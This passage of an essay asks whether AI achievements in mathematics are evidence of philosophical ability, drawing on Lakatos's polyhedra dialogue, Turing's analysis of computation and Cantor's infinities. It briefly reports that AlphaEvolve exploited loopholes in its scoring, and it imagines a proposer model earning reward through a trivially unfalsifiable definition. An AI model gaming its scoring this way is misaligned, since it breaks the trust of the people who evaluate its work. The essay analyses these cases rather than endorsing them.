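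OpenAI's release could have the same effect on hundreds of areas at once. TechSpot reports that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had already signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. People could still learn from the proofs, as they eventually learnt from Thurston's. Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in the 372 results could use them in many ways, although the day after the release almost nobody understood any of the proofs.

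### AI systems as posers of problems and makers of concepts

We have much less evidence about AI's taste than about its ability to prove things, and most of it comes from systems that replace taste with a score a program can compute. One is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models write programs, keep the ones that score well and modify them. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried it on 67 problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. Sometimes it turned a pattern in a few cases into a formula for all cases, which is a step towards framing a conjecture. But the four mathematicians chose the problems and decided how to score the answers, and AlphaEvolve would exploit loopholes they left in the scoring.

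Other researchers have tried to generate conjectures directly. *LeanConjecturer* (2025), by Naoto Onda, Kazumi Kasaura and colleagues, describes a system that wrote 12,289 conjectures based on 40 files from Lean's library. They kept the 3,776 that were well-formed and that one of Lean's standard automatic methods could not prove. This is a sensible way to produce practice problems for a theorem prover, but it would not distinguish an important conjecture, such as Khot's, from a pointless one that is also hard to prove.

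In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), George Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to measure how interesting a mathematical concept is. A language model wrote and improved scoring formulas, and another program used the scores to decide which concepts to explore. The formulas were judged by how many standard concepts in elementary number theory and the theory of finite fields they led the program to rediscover. The model's formulas did better than hand-written ones, but this test measures agreement with past mathematicians. Dedekind would have received no credit for defining ideals, because they were not yet a standard concept.

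Language models also have only a partial grasp of what interests people. In *A Matter of Interest* (2025), Shubhra Mishra, Yuka Machino and colleagues asked language models and people, including former olympiad contestants, how interesting they found various problems. Many of the models broadly agreed with people about which problems were interesting, but most did much worse at identifying people's reasons. Today's models may do better. Leech and colleagues mention an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open problems, 90 of which OpenAI claims to have solved. It is unclear whether such a ranking adds anything to what mathematicians have already written about the problems.

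The most impressive evidence is in the proofs themselves. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who has spent much of her career trying to prove Khot's conjecture, found that the AI proof rests on "a completely new bizarre code", built by a strange recursive construction. Such a code is a way of writing information with enough repetition that a few random checks will reveal errors. She still suspects there is a proof using a more natural code. She also told Aaronson, her husband, that the paper was too badly written to read without AI help. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better exposition in future releases. Moshkovitz also imagined a future that would be "heavenly" for mathematicians with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out, which assumes people will still supply many of the ideas.

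Another proof in the release depended on avoiding a definition. In 1970 mathematicians learnt that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Many hoped to show the same for solutions in fractions by using a certain kind of formula to define the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody could find one. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's proof does without such a definition, though it relies on two other new results from the release. It takes good judgement to abandon the usual approach after more than fifty years.

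But a verifier can reward judgement of this kind. A model that often abandons hopeless approaches, or invents useful codes, will finish more proofs, so training it to finish proofs should make it better at both. Khot's conjecture and Dedekind's ideals were good in another way, because they gave other people something worth doing. Training a system only to solve the problems it receives would not obviously teach it to do that.

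The difference is clearer in the result that prompted Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's model proved that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The number theorist Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined proving this without proving the hypothesis itself. Less than seven weeks later, Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis, and the 7/8 theorem became redundant, as Kummer's had. The paper's lasting value now depends on its methods, which include a new sieve, a technique for counting numbers by removing those with certain factors. Four other papers in the release cite it, although Leech and colleagues quote a reader who saw "nothing much" original in it. It is too early to say whether mathematicians will want the sieve for anything else.

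### Whether a proof has to be understood

De Toffoli and Duede go further than Thurston, arguing that a proof has a special status because it lets people believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word. Mathematicians do trust one another about areas they don't know well, but in principle any of them can check a proof, because proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable. If nobody can grasp the key ideas of the Riemann proof, nobody can believe the hypothesis on the basis of those ideas, and the Lean code isn't a proof in the sense that made proofs valuable.

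An obvious reply is that a checked theorem is known to be true whether or not anyone understands why, so an engineer can rely on it without finding it illuminating. Thomas Hales's experience supports this. In 1998 he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all of it, so Hales and a large team formalised the proof and removed the doubt. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says that what matters to him is mathematics' "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization".

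De Toffoli and Duede could answer that believing Lean is just another way of taking someone's word. But running Lean is more like using a calculator than trusting an expert, since anyone can repeat the check on a different computer with different software. Repeating it can take a powerful computer, though. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic had to give him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory before he could compile the code, but he still didn't have to trust Anthropic's mathematics.

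So I think the reply is right about knowledge, while Thurston was right that mathematicians want more than knowledge.

Philosophers cannot use the same reply, because Lean cannot check their premises. If an AI system produced a 250,000-page argument that people have free will, and nobody could follow it, nobody would have much reason to accept its premises. A reliable answer that nobody understood could still be useful, for example to a government deciding how much weight to give animal suffering. But without an independent check, the government would have little reason to think the answer was reliable.

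### Taste as evidence about philosophy

An AI's skill at choosing problems and making definitions would be better evidence of how well it would do in philosophy than the problems it has solved. When Khot framed his conjecture and Dedekind defined ideals, they had no program that could check whether they had chosen well. Philosophers are in the same position when they draw a distinction.

The similarity has limits, because mathematicians eventually get a kind of test of their choices of problems and definitions. Anyone can check that ideals made factorisation unique. Khot's conjecture had consequences that people could prove, and it turned out to be true. A philosophical distinction may clear up a confusion or shorten an argument, but philosophers can keep disagreeing about whether it has. An AI system could therefore develop excellent taste in mathematics by learning which definitions lead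 to theorems, but this might not help it much in philosophy.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the kind of taste matters. Suppose that inventing a strange code to finish an assigned proof had a probability of 0.7 under the general-reasoning hypothesis and 0.6 under the verifier hypothesis. Seeing it would raise the probability of the general-reasoning hypothesis from 50% to only 54%. Now suppose that an AI system, without being given a problem, proposed a definition that mathematicians adopted because it made sense of a whole area. If this had a probability of 0.5 under the general-reasoning hypothesis and 0.25 under the verifier hypothesis, seeing it would raise the probability of the general-reasoning hypothesis from 50% to 67%. That is between the 58% for success with written proofs and the 75% for a new distinction that philosophers adopt on its merits.

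No clear example of such a definition exists yet. This is only weak evidence that AI systems lack taste, because people have mostly asked them to solve problems, and mathematicians can take decades to find out how useful a definition is. More than twenty years passed between Kummer's ideal numbers and Dedekind's ideals, and the proofs in OpenAI's release are two months old.

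## Euler's formula for polyhedra and the revision of definitions

Philosophers often propose a definition, meet a counterexample and revise the definition. If mathematicians work in the same way, an AI system that learnt to do this in mathematics might also be able to do it in philosophy. The philosopher Imre Lakatos made the best-known case that mathematicians do work this way, in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963). In it, an imaginary teacher and pupils argue about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, and footnotes give the real history of the problem. Lakatos thought mathematics grows mainly by improving guesses through criticism, and much less by accumulating theorems that nobody can doubt.

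### The formula and Cauchy's proof

Around 1750 Euler noticed a pattern in the number of corners (V), edges (E) and faces (F) of a polyhedron:

V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A pyramid with a square base gives 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. The teacher offers the class a proof that the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in the 1810s. It has three steps:

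1. Remove one face, imagine that the rest of the surface is rubber, and stretch it flat. The cube now gives 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The cube's five remaining squares need five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Take the triangles away one at a time. Each time you lose either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and one corner, so the total still doesn't change. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

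The total was therefore 1 all along, and putting back the missing face makes it 2.

A pupil objects that if you remove a triangle from the middle of the network, you lose a face but no edges or corners. The cube still obeys the formula, so the objection damages the proof but not the conjecture. The teacher replies that you should only remove triangles from the boundary, but the pupil finds an order of removal that fails even then. The teacher then claims only that some order works. According to Lakatos, nobody offered a proof of that until 1941.

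### Solids that break the formula

Other objections count against the conjecture itself. In 1812–13 Simon Lhuilier described a cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside it, an idea he got from crystals in a friend's collection that had other crystals inside them. The solid has the corners, edges and faces of two cubes, so the total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Lhuilier also described a picture frame. A frame made of four bars that meet at slanting joints has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, so its total is 0.

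Even the counting depends on definitions. If the frame has no joints, its front and back are each a single ring-shaped face. The total is then 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, and the frame seems to obey the formula after all.

One pupil wants to give up the conjecture. The others try to save it, and Lakatos gives their methods names.

Monster-barring means redefining "polyhedron" to exclude the awkward case. A pupil, Delta, says that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so the hollow cube is really two polyhedra. When someone joins two tetrahedra along an edge, for which V − E + F = 3, Delta adds that exactly two faces must meet at each edge. Delta then adds another clause to exclude the frame. A classmate sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything made of polygons for which V − E + F = 2, and Lakatos notes that the nineteenth-century mathematician Richard Baltzer actually proposed this.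 *Mathematical Monsters* (2019) points out that people use the same trick outside mathematics under other names. The most familiar is probably "no true Scotsman".

Exception-barring accepts the counterexamples and restricts the theorem. Beta first excludes solids with hollows or tunnels, then has to exclude joined tetrahedra, and finally limits the theorem to convex solids, which have no dents. The restricted theorem is safer, but it leaves out many solids that obey the formula. An L-shaped block isn't convex, yet it gives 12 − 18 + 8 = 2. Beta also chose convexity without looking at the proof, which never uses it.

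Monster-adjustment reinterprets a counterexample so that it fits the formula. Kepler's "urchin" is a spiky solid that you can see as having 12 corners, 30 edges and 12 star-shaped faces, which gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. Rho says that the faces are really the 60 triangles on the outside of the spikes, which makes 32 corners and 90 edges, and 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Both counts are consistent, and nothing about the urchin itself shows which is right.

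### How a failed proof produces a concept

The teacher prefers what Lakatos calls lemma-incorporation, which means finding the step of the proof that fails and making it a condition of the theorem. The hollow cube and the frame both fail at the first step, because you can't stretch either flat after removing one face. So the teacher calls a polyhedron "simple" if you can stretch it flat in this way, and claims the formula only for simple polyhedra.

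A pupil then puts a small cube on top of a larger one. This solid is simple, but it gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The proof fails at its second step because the top of the larger cube is now a ring. A line from the ring's outer edge to its inner edge doesn't cut it in two, so the line adds an edge without adding a face. The proof needs only that any diagonal cuts a face into two pieces, which is a much weaker condition than the triangular faces Beta expects the teacher to require. The teacher calls faces that meet this condition "simply-connected" and arrives at a better theorem, which again covers the L-shaped block: V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron whose faces are all simply-connected.

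Even this theorem has a gap, because a cylinder has three faces, two edges and no corners, which gives 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 rather than 2. Gamma argues that the cylinder's circular faces are simply-connected because they have no diagonals, which makes it trivially true that every diagonal cuts its face in two. Alpha objects that everyone had assumed there would be at least one diagonal. Someone writing the condition in Lean would have to choose between these readings, because Lean treats a claim about all the members of an empty collection as true.

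Feferman (1981), in *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics*, thinks another of Lakatos's examples shows the method more clearly. In 1821 Cauchy claimed to prove that if you add up infinitely many continuous functions, and the sum settles down to a definite value at every point, then the result is also continuous. But Fourier had already studied the sum

sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

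and its graph has jumps. In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel pointed out the exception and retreated to a safe class of functions, as Beta did with convex solids. In 1847 Philipp Seidel went back to Cauchy's proof and found its hidden assumption. Write f for the full sum and sₙ for the sum of its first n terms. Cauchy had assumed only that at each point x, sₙ(x) gets as close as you like to f(x) once n is large enough. His proof needed one value of n to be large enough for all points at once. In Fourier's example, you need more and more terms as you approach a jump, so no single value works. Mathematicians call the stronger condition uniform convergence, and students still learn it long after Cauchy's mistake stopped mattering to anyone else.

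In the case of polyhedra, mathematicians eventually did better than excluding the frame. Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, describes how a counterexample can lead to a more general formula, for instance one with a new term that is zero in the original cases. Here the new term is the genus, g, which counts the holes through a solid:

V − E + F = 2 − 2g

The cube has no holes, so the total is 2. The frame has one, so the total is 0, and a frame with two openings would give −2. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, credit Henri Poincaré with proving this in 1895. Poincaré's approach also led to a formula that covers the hollow cube:

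V − E + F = b₀ − b₁ + b₂

For the surface of a solid, b₀ is the number of separate pieces, b₁ is twice the number of holes, and b₂ is the number of pieces that enclose a space. The frame gives 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 and the hollow cube gives 2 − 0 + 2 = 4, so the formula covers both "monsters" as ordinary cases.

### The same cycle in philosophy

The debate about personal identity is closer to the story of the polyhedra than Gettier's counterexamples to a definition of knowledge, which are probably the most famous in philosophy. In 1694 John Locke proposed, on the usual reading, that you are the same person as someone in the past if you remember that person's experiences. In 1785 Thomas Reid imagined an old general who remembers capturing a flag as a young officer but has forgotten being flogged as a boy, which he still remembered when he was the officer. Locke's view then implies that the general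 is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general isn't the boy, which is impossible. Later philosophers repaired the definition by allowing chains of memories, so that the general is the boy if he remembers being someone who remembered being the boy.

In the twentieth century, philosophers found a harder case. Suppose surgeons put each half of a woman's brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with her memories. A chain of memories connects each of them to her. But they are two people, so they can't both be her.

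Philosophers have tried all of the pupils' methods. Some refuse to consider the case because they think we can't learn what a person is from such far-fetched stories. Others restrict the definition by adding that memories preserve identity only if they don't branch. David Lewis reinterpreted the case, arguing that there were two people all along, who shared a body until the operation. Derek Parfit made the most radical revision. He argued that what matters in survival is a psychological connection, not identity, and that someone can have this connection with two later people at once.

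Up to this point the debates are very similar. Reid's objection is as decisive as the picture frame, and few philosophers would now defend the definition he attacked. But Locke had no proof that memory was enough for identity, so nobody had a failed step to turn into a condition. The rule against branching therefore looks like one of Beta's exceptions. It gives the right number of people, but it is hard to see why your survival should depend on whether someone else wakes up in the next room.

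Mathematicians could also prove one theorem about surfaces and another about solids, and keep the definitions that led to the best theorems, without having to discover what "polyhedron" really meant. The woman facing the operation wants to know whether she will survive it, and she won't find out by choosing a definition of "survive". Parfit's answer resembles the genus formula because it replaces the original question with one that handles the difficult case better. But nobody has proved that it is the right replacement, and philosophers still disagree about it.

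### Objections to Lakatos

Feferman thinks Lakatos found a real pattern but greatly exaggerated it. Lakatos worked through only two examples in detail, and he dated the discovery of his favourite method to the 1840s, which leaves most of the earlier history of mathematics unexplained. Mathematicians have also made a lot of progress without counterexamples. They developed group theory, for instance, largely because it organised results they already had. All of Lakatos's conjectures are about whether everything of one kind has some property, whereas many theorems are about whether something exists, such as a way to construct a regular 17-sided polygon with ruler and compass.

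Feferman's most serious objection to Lakatos is that in a settled field like number theory, mathematicians have criticised one another's proofs for more than two thousand years without ever having to revise the concept of a whole number. Once they have a proof, they stop guessing. AI's greatest successes fit this description much better than they fit Lakatos's. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis as Riemann stated it in 1859, and nobody had to change a definition to save it.

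Lakatos had a partial reply. The teacher in his dialogue admits that proofs may not improve conjectures in mature theories and says that the pattern belongs mainly to young, growing ones. *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (2013) notes that Lakatos never said exactly how widely his ideas applied, and mentions an argument that he didn't mean them to cover the established mathematics of the twentieth century. He did think they applied to the study of formal systems, which was growing quickly when he wrote. Currie agrees that formalising a theory can open up new questions for informal research. Limiting Lakatos's claim mainly to growing theories makes it more plausible. It may also make the claim more relevant to philosophy, where people still argue about most of the basic concepts.

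Currie raises a difficulty that Lakatos didn't solve. If you keep stretching the word "polyhedron" to find new counterexamples, you could end up asking how many edges a continuous function has. Currie doubts that any general rule separates fruitful stretching from the merely annoying kind, so mathematicians have to rely on taste.

Feferman also complains that nothing in Lakatos's account is specific to mathematics, since his "proofs" could just as well be more or less convincing arguments. This is a fair criticism of a theory of mathematics. But if Feferman is right, mathematicians and philosophers share a general method of improving ideas, and an AI system that mastered it in one field would start with an advantage in the other. He adds that such a method could explain only a few rough features of how mathematics grows. The method wouldn't include the standard of proof that let mathematicians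 settle the argument about polyhedra.

### AI systems that use the cycle

Programs have used Lakatos's methods since the 2000s, when Alison Pease and colleagues built one in which several agents formed conjectures and revised them after finding counterexamples. *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument* (2018) describes how Pease and colleagues later turned Lakatos's patterns into the rules of a dialogue game, implemented in software, in which players take turns to propose, attack and repair a conjecture.

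Aggarwal and colleagues built a system that had to rediscover the general formula for polyhedra. One agent proposes statements that fit data about surfaces, such as spheres and rings. A sceptical agent tries to make it fail by shifting attention to different surfaces, much as Lhuilier drew attention to the frame. An automated prover then tries to prove each statement. The proposing agent gets its largest reward for a nontrivial statement that the prover can prove, and a small one for longer statements.

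The system, running on an ordinary laptop, connected V − E + F with the numbers b₀, b₁ and b₂, although nobody had given it either expression. In the experiment closest to Euler's situation, 12.7% of the statements it proved contained V − E + F or b₁. The figure was 5.9% without the sceptical agent and 7.0% without the reward for provable statements. When Aggarwal and colleagues used only the program that fits formulas to data, none of its 750 statements contained either expression.

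This is good evidence that criticism and proof help a system find useful concepts, but the task was easier than Poincaré's. The system received each surface as a pair of matrices, along with standard measurements of them, and b₁ is one of those measurements minus another. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that realising this kind of algebra describes shapes at all was a breakthrough. The sceptical agent could only choose among surfaces that people had supplied, so it couldn't invent a picture frame, and neither agent could argue about whether a frame was a polyhedron.

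Systems that work on current research usually keep the conjecture fixed. *EULER* (Ren, 2026) describes a system that tries to solve a problem by translating it into another area of mathematics and bringing the answer back. Given 120 recent conjectures, it proved 10, refuted 3 and obtained partial results on 45. Tests designed to catch bad translations reduced its wrong conclusions from 9 to 3. This criticism is useful for improving the system's arguments, but it doesn't revise the conjectures.

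In *A First Proof Sprint* (2026), AI agents under human supervision drafted proofs for ten research problems in less than two hours. Over about 55 hours of work, the ten apparent solutions turned into a mixture of full proofs, partial results and results that depended on unproved assumptions. The paper compares this process to Lakatos's cycle. The supervision makes it hard to tell how much of the criticism the agents could have done alone.

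A better test would start from a refuted conjecture, such as the Jacobian conjecture, which Claude refuted in higher dimensions. If an AI system worked out which extra condition makes the conjecture true, and mathematicians found that condition useful elsewhere, the system would have done what Seidel did for Cauchy's theorem.

Even that would be weaker evidence about philosophy than it might seem, because Aggarwal and colleagues have shown that a reward for provable statements can help produce new concepts. In the earlier example, a definition that mathematicians adopted raised the probability of the general-reasoning hypothesis from 50% to 67%. If you raise the probability of such a definition under the verifier hypothesis from 0.25 to 0.35 because of their result, the probability of the general-reasoning hypothesis rises only to 59%.

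Developers could try to run the same cycle on personal identity. One model would propose definitions, another would look for counterexamples, and the first would earn a reward for every definition that survived. Today's models could probably produce many definitions and counterexamples. But the first model could earn its reward most easily by copying Baltzer, since "a later person is you if and only if that person is you" has no counterexamples. Aggarwal and colleagues could filter out trivial statements because they had a prover and a fixed set of surfaces. For personal identity, someone would have to judge whether each revision explained anything or merely avoided the latest objection, and philosophers already disagree about that for the rule against branching.

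## Turing's analysis of computation and other philosophical questions that became mathematics

Some questions that began in philosophy now have mathematical answers. The best example is the question of what a person can work out just by following rules, which Alan Turing answered in 1936. Mathematicians have done something similar for questions about infinity and chance. If AI systems could turn more philosophical questions into mathematical ones, they could work on them with their skill at proving theorems. But in each of these earlier cases, someone had to choose a definition before anyone could prove anything, and that choice looks much more like philosophy than the proofs do.

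### Why anyone needed a definition of "method"

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a method of telling whether any given formula of basic logic is provable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) reports that they called this the main problem of mathematical logic and expected it to have a solution. Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church each showed that no such method exists. To do so, they had to define "method", because their proofs had to cover every possible method, including those nobody had thought of. If someone had found a method instead, no definition would have been needed, because people could have examined it and seen that it worked.

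Logicians already had a rough idea of what a systematic method was. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions, it finishes after a finite number of steps, and a person could carry it out with pencil and paper without insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example. But "insight" is too vague to use in a proof. Turing compared the phrase "systematic method" to the word "vegetable", which people understand well enough in ordinary use, though it is unclear whether tomatoes or coal count.

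### A clerk with a pencil

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing asked what such a person does. *Turing and Post on Computability* (Epstein and Carnielli, 1989) reprints his argument.

The clerk writes symbols on squared paper. Children use both dimensions of the page when they do arithmetic, but Turing thought they could always avoid this, so he assumed the paper is a long strip, or tape. He also assumed a finite number of symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would be so similar that the clerk would confuse them. This limit matters little, because the clerk can write a string of symbols instead of a single new one, as we do when we write any whole number using the digits 0 to 9.

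The clerk's attention is limited too. Nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. So the clerk takes in at most B squares at once and moves their gaze at most L squares at a time, for some fixed numbers B and L.

The clerk's next action depends only on the symbols in view and the clerk's state of mind, such as remembering to carry a 1. Turing assumed that only finitely many states of mind matter, again because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. A clerk who needs to remember more can write it down. Any operation breaks down into simple steps. Each step changes at most one symbol or moves the clerk's gaze, and may also change the clerk's state of mind.

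It follows that a finite table can describe everything the clerk does. For each state of mind and each group of visible symbols, the table gives the symbol to write, the place to look and the next state. A machine can follow such a table. For example, this one adds 1 to a number written in binary, starting from the last digit:

- If the square contains 1, write 0 and move one square to the left.
- If the square contains 0 or is blank, write 1 and stop.

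Given 1011 (eleven), the machine changes the last two 1s to 0s and then the 0 before them to a 1, giving 1100 (twelve). A standard Turing machine reads only one square at a time, but it can imitate a clerk who sees B squares at once by reading them one after another.

Turing gave a second version of the argument to answer the possible objection that a state of mind is too mysterious to put in a table. In this version, the clerk does one step at a sitting, then leaves and forgets the work. The clerk therefore needs a note explaining how to continue, and the note can replace the state of mind.

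The mathematics in Turing's argument is easy. The hard part was working out which features of a person doing sums matter to computation, such as limited attention, and which don't, such as the shape of the paper. Once he had defined computation, Turing could prove that no machine solves Hilbert and Ackermann's problem. The 1970 theorem about whole-number solutions of polynomial equations relies on the same idea of an algorithm.

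### Why the definition persuaded people

Church had published a definition a few months earlier, based on functions whose values you can find by repeatedly substituting one expression for another. Kurt Gödel, building on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, had defined "recursive" functions using equations that relate a function's values to one another. Neither definition mentions a clerk or a machine, but Church, his student Stephen Kleene and Turing proved that all three definitions pick out the same functions of whole numbers. Emil Post, who didn't know of Turing's work, described a worker who walks along a row of boxes making and erasing marks. Post's definition and every serious proposal since have also picked out these functions.

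Many people consider this agreement very strong evidence that the definitions are right. The logician Georg Kreisel was less impressed, because the definitions could all share a systematic error. An earlier definition had already proved too narrow. In the 1920s one could hope that the "primitive recursive" functions included everything a person could calculate by rule. These are the functions you can build by repeating simpler ones a number of times fixed in advance, as multiplication repeats addition and powers repeat multiplication. In 1928 Ackermann described a function that moves to the next operation in this sequence each time its input grows. It eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function, so it cannot be one of them, but anyone with enough paper can calculate it.

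Gödel called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", even though it covers the same functions as Turing's. He changed his mind only when he saw Turing's analysis, which he later described as correct beyond any doubt. Turing's description of the clerk gave him a reason to think the definitions were right, which a proof that they agree could not provide.

### Why the thesis is not a theorem

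The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything a person can compute by following rules. The converse is easy to prove, since a person can follow a machine's table of instructions. Turing in effect proved that the thesis is true if he correctly described how a human clerk computes. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has shown with mathematical certainty that his description is correct. Turing's student Robin Gandy, for instance, thought Turing had dealt with two-dimensional paper much too quickly. Squares that touch on a page may end up far apart on a tape, so it isn't obvious that small, local steps on the page remain so on the tape.

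Turing knew he hadn't proved the thesis. He wrote that every argument for it must be an appeal to intuition, and later said of a similar claim that propaganda suited it better than proof. Post thought Church was wrong to present the thesis as a definition, because this would stop people from testing it. He preferred to call it a working hypothesis, which might in time become something like a law of nature.

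Some logicians still hope to prove that Turing's analysis of computation is correct. Saul Kripke argued that a computation is a kind of deduction in which each step follows from the instructions. If you can state every such deduction in standard logic, then a theorem of Gödel's guarantees that standard logic can prove each step, and Turing had already shown that a machine can find every proof in standard logic. The argument is elegant, but it assumes that standard logic can express any mathematical argument. That assumption is another claim about how well a formal system matches an informal idea, so accepting it still requires judgement.

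Mathematicians rely on such judgements more often than they notice. *Computability Course Lecture 1*, a set of slides from the University of Helsinki, lists several, including the claim that the Riemann integral captures the idea of the area under a curve. That claim needed revising. For example, the function that is 1 at every fraction and 0 everywhere else has no Riemann integral, but Henri Lebesgue's later definition gives it an area of 0, which most mathematicians now think is right.

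### Gödel's objection

In 1972 Gödel published a note claiming that Turing had made a philosophical error by ignoring the fact that minds develop. *Intuition and Ingenuity* (2022) quotes the note in full. Gödel argued that people understand abstract terms more precisely as they use them, and keep acquiring new ones. So a mind may have finitely many states at each stage, but the number could grow without limit as the mind carries out a procedure. His example was how set theorists think of stronger and stronger axioms about infinity. He admitted that nobody understood this process well enough to turn it into a definite procedure.

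Kleene called the idea "pie in the sky". He thought a method has to be something you can explain completely to another person before either of you starts, which rules out instructions that depend on what you will come to understand later. Hao Wang, who discussed these questions with Gödel, argued that even if a mind keeps developing, its stages might follow one another according to a rule, and then a computer could keep up by modifying itself by the same rule.

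*Intuition and Ingenuity* argues that Kleene misunderstood Gödel, who never doubted Turing's definition of a mechanical procedure but wanted to know whether people also have systematic procedures that are not mechanical. This seems right, and it separates the question of what rule-following can achieve, which mathematicians took over, from the question of whether human thinking is anything more than rule-following, which philosophers kept. Turing made the philosophers' question much clearer, because they can now ask whether minds can reliably work out a function that no Turing machine can compute.

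Turing's argument is about what a person can compute with a pencil, so it also leaves open what physical devices can compute. An imaginary machine that takes one second for its first step, and half as long for each step as for the one before, would finish infinitely many steps in two seconds and could compute things that no Turing machine can. Whether anyone could build a device that can compute more than a Turing machine can depends on the laws of physics.

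### Galileo's squares and Cantor's infinities

Turing's description of the clerk had no serious rival. With infinity, people had two attractive ideas that contradict each other. Picciotto, in *Galileo on Infinity*, reproduces a dialogue of 1638 in which Galileo asks whether there are more whole numbers than squares. It seems that there must be, because 2, 3, 5 and many others aren't squares. Squares also get rarer. They make up a tenth of the numbers up to 100, but only a thousandth of the numbers up to a million. On the other hand, every number has exactly one square, so you can pair them off:

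1 ↔ 1, 2 ↔ 4, 3 ↔ 9, 4 ↔ 16, …

Neither side has anything left over, so the two sides seem to have equally many members. Galileo concluded that "equal", "greater" and "less" don't apply to infinite quantities.

In the nineteenth century Georg Cantor decided that pairing was what mattered. Two collections have the same size if you can pair off their members, so there are exactly as many squares as whole numbers. This would be a dull theory if all infinite collections turned out to be the same size, but Cantor proved that they don't. Cantor, in *On an elementary question in set theory*, gives his simplest proof, from 1891. Consider endless sequences of the letters m and w, and suppose that someone claims to have listed them all. The list might begin:

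1. **m** m m m …
2. w **w** w w …
3. m w **m** w …
4. w m m **w** …

Swapping m and w along the bold diagonal gives w m w m …, which differs from the first sequence in its first place, from the second in its second place, and so on, so it can't be on the list. Any list leaves out a sequence in the same way, so there are more of these sequences than whole numbers.

Turing used a version of this argument. You can put all the tables for Turing machines in a numbered list, but Cantor's method shows that you can't do this with all the decimals. So there are decimals that no machine can write out.

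Lean can check these theorems, but it can't check whether pairing is the right way to compare infinite collections. Gödel thought it was the only way. The number of things in a collection surely doesn't change if you alter their colours or move them around. If you can pair off the members of two collections, you could in principle alter each member of one until it was just like its partner in the other, so the two collections must have the same number of members.

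Mancosu (2009), in *Measuring the Size of Infinite Collections of Natural Numbers*, replies that Gödel assumed what he was trying to prove. Rearranging a finite collection obviously doesn't change its size, but someone who thinks the whole is always greater than the part has no reason to accept this for infinite collections. That view goes back at least to the ninth century, when Thabit ibn Qurra argued that the even numbers are half of all the numbers, because one number in every two is even.

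Mathematicians have recently made the rival idea precise. In the theory of numerosities, you count the members of each collection up to 0, up to 1, up to 2 and so on, and compare the running totals. Removing one member always makes a collection smaller. You can also set up the theory so that the number of squares is exactly the square root of the number of whole numbers, which fits Galileo's observation that there are 1,000 squares up to a million.

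Awkwardly, the theory sometimes needs an arbitrary choice to compare the sizes of two collections. If you include 0, the running totals are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 for the even numbers and 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 for the odd numbers. The even numbers are ahead at every other position, and the totals are equal at the rest. You have to decide which of these positions count, and nothing about the numbers determines the answer. Depending on your choice, there is either one more even number than there are odd numbers, or equally many of each.

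Cantor's theory doesn't have this problem, and it has proved far more useful. Cantor showed, for example, that you can list all the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. You can't list all the real numbers, so nearly all of them solve no such equation, which was hard to guess from the few examples then known. Mancosu quotes the mathematician Jeremy Avigad, who thinks the value of such a theory depends on how deep its ideas are and how they interact with the rest of mathematics. By that standard, which is a matter of taste, Cantor's theory is much better. That makes his definition the best one for mathematicians, but it doesn't quite answer Galileo's question.

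The difference matters in ethics. Suppose two worlds each contain infinitely many people, labelled 1, 2, 3 and so on, and everyone is happy in the first but only the even-numbered people are happy in the second. By Cantor's definition, both worlds contain the same number of happy people. Most of us would still say the first is better, and a utilitarian who wants to agree must count some other way. Cantor's theory also leaves some questions about its own infinities open, since the standard axioms can't determine whether there is a size between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers.

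### From wagers to Kolmogorov's axioms

Probability began with a question about fairness. In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat discussed how two gamblers should divide the stakes if they have to stop a game early. Suppose each has put in 32 coins, the first to win three rounds takes all 64, and one player leads by two rounds to one. If she wins the next round she gets all 64, and if she loses, the players are level and each should get 32. So she is certain of 32 coins and has an even chance of the other 32, which makes her fair share 32 + 16 = 48.

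This works because both players accept that each round is an even chance. For a long time mathematicians disagreed about what that means. In 1933 Andrei Kolmogorov avoided the question by listing rules that probabilities must obey, whatever they are:

- No event has a probability below 0.
- The probability that one of the possible outcomes occurs is 1.
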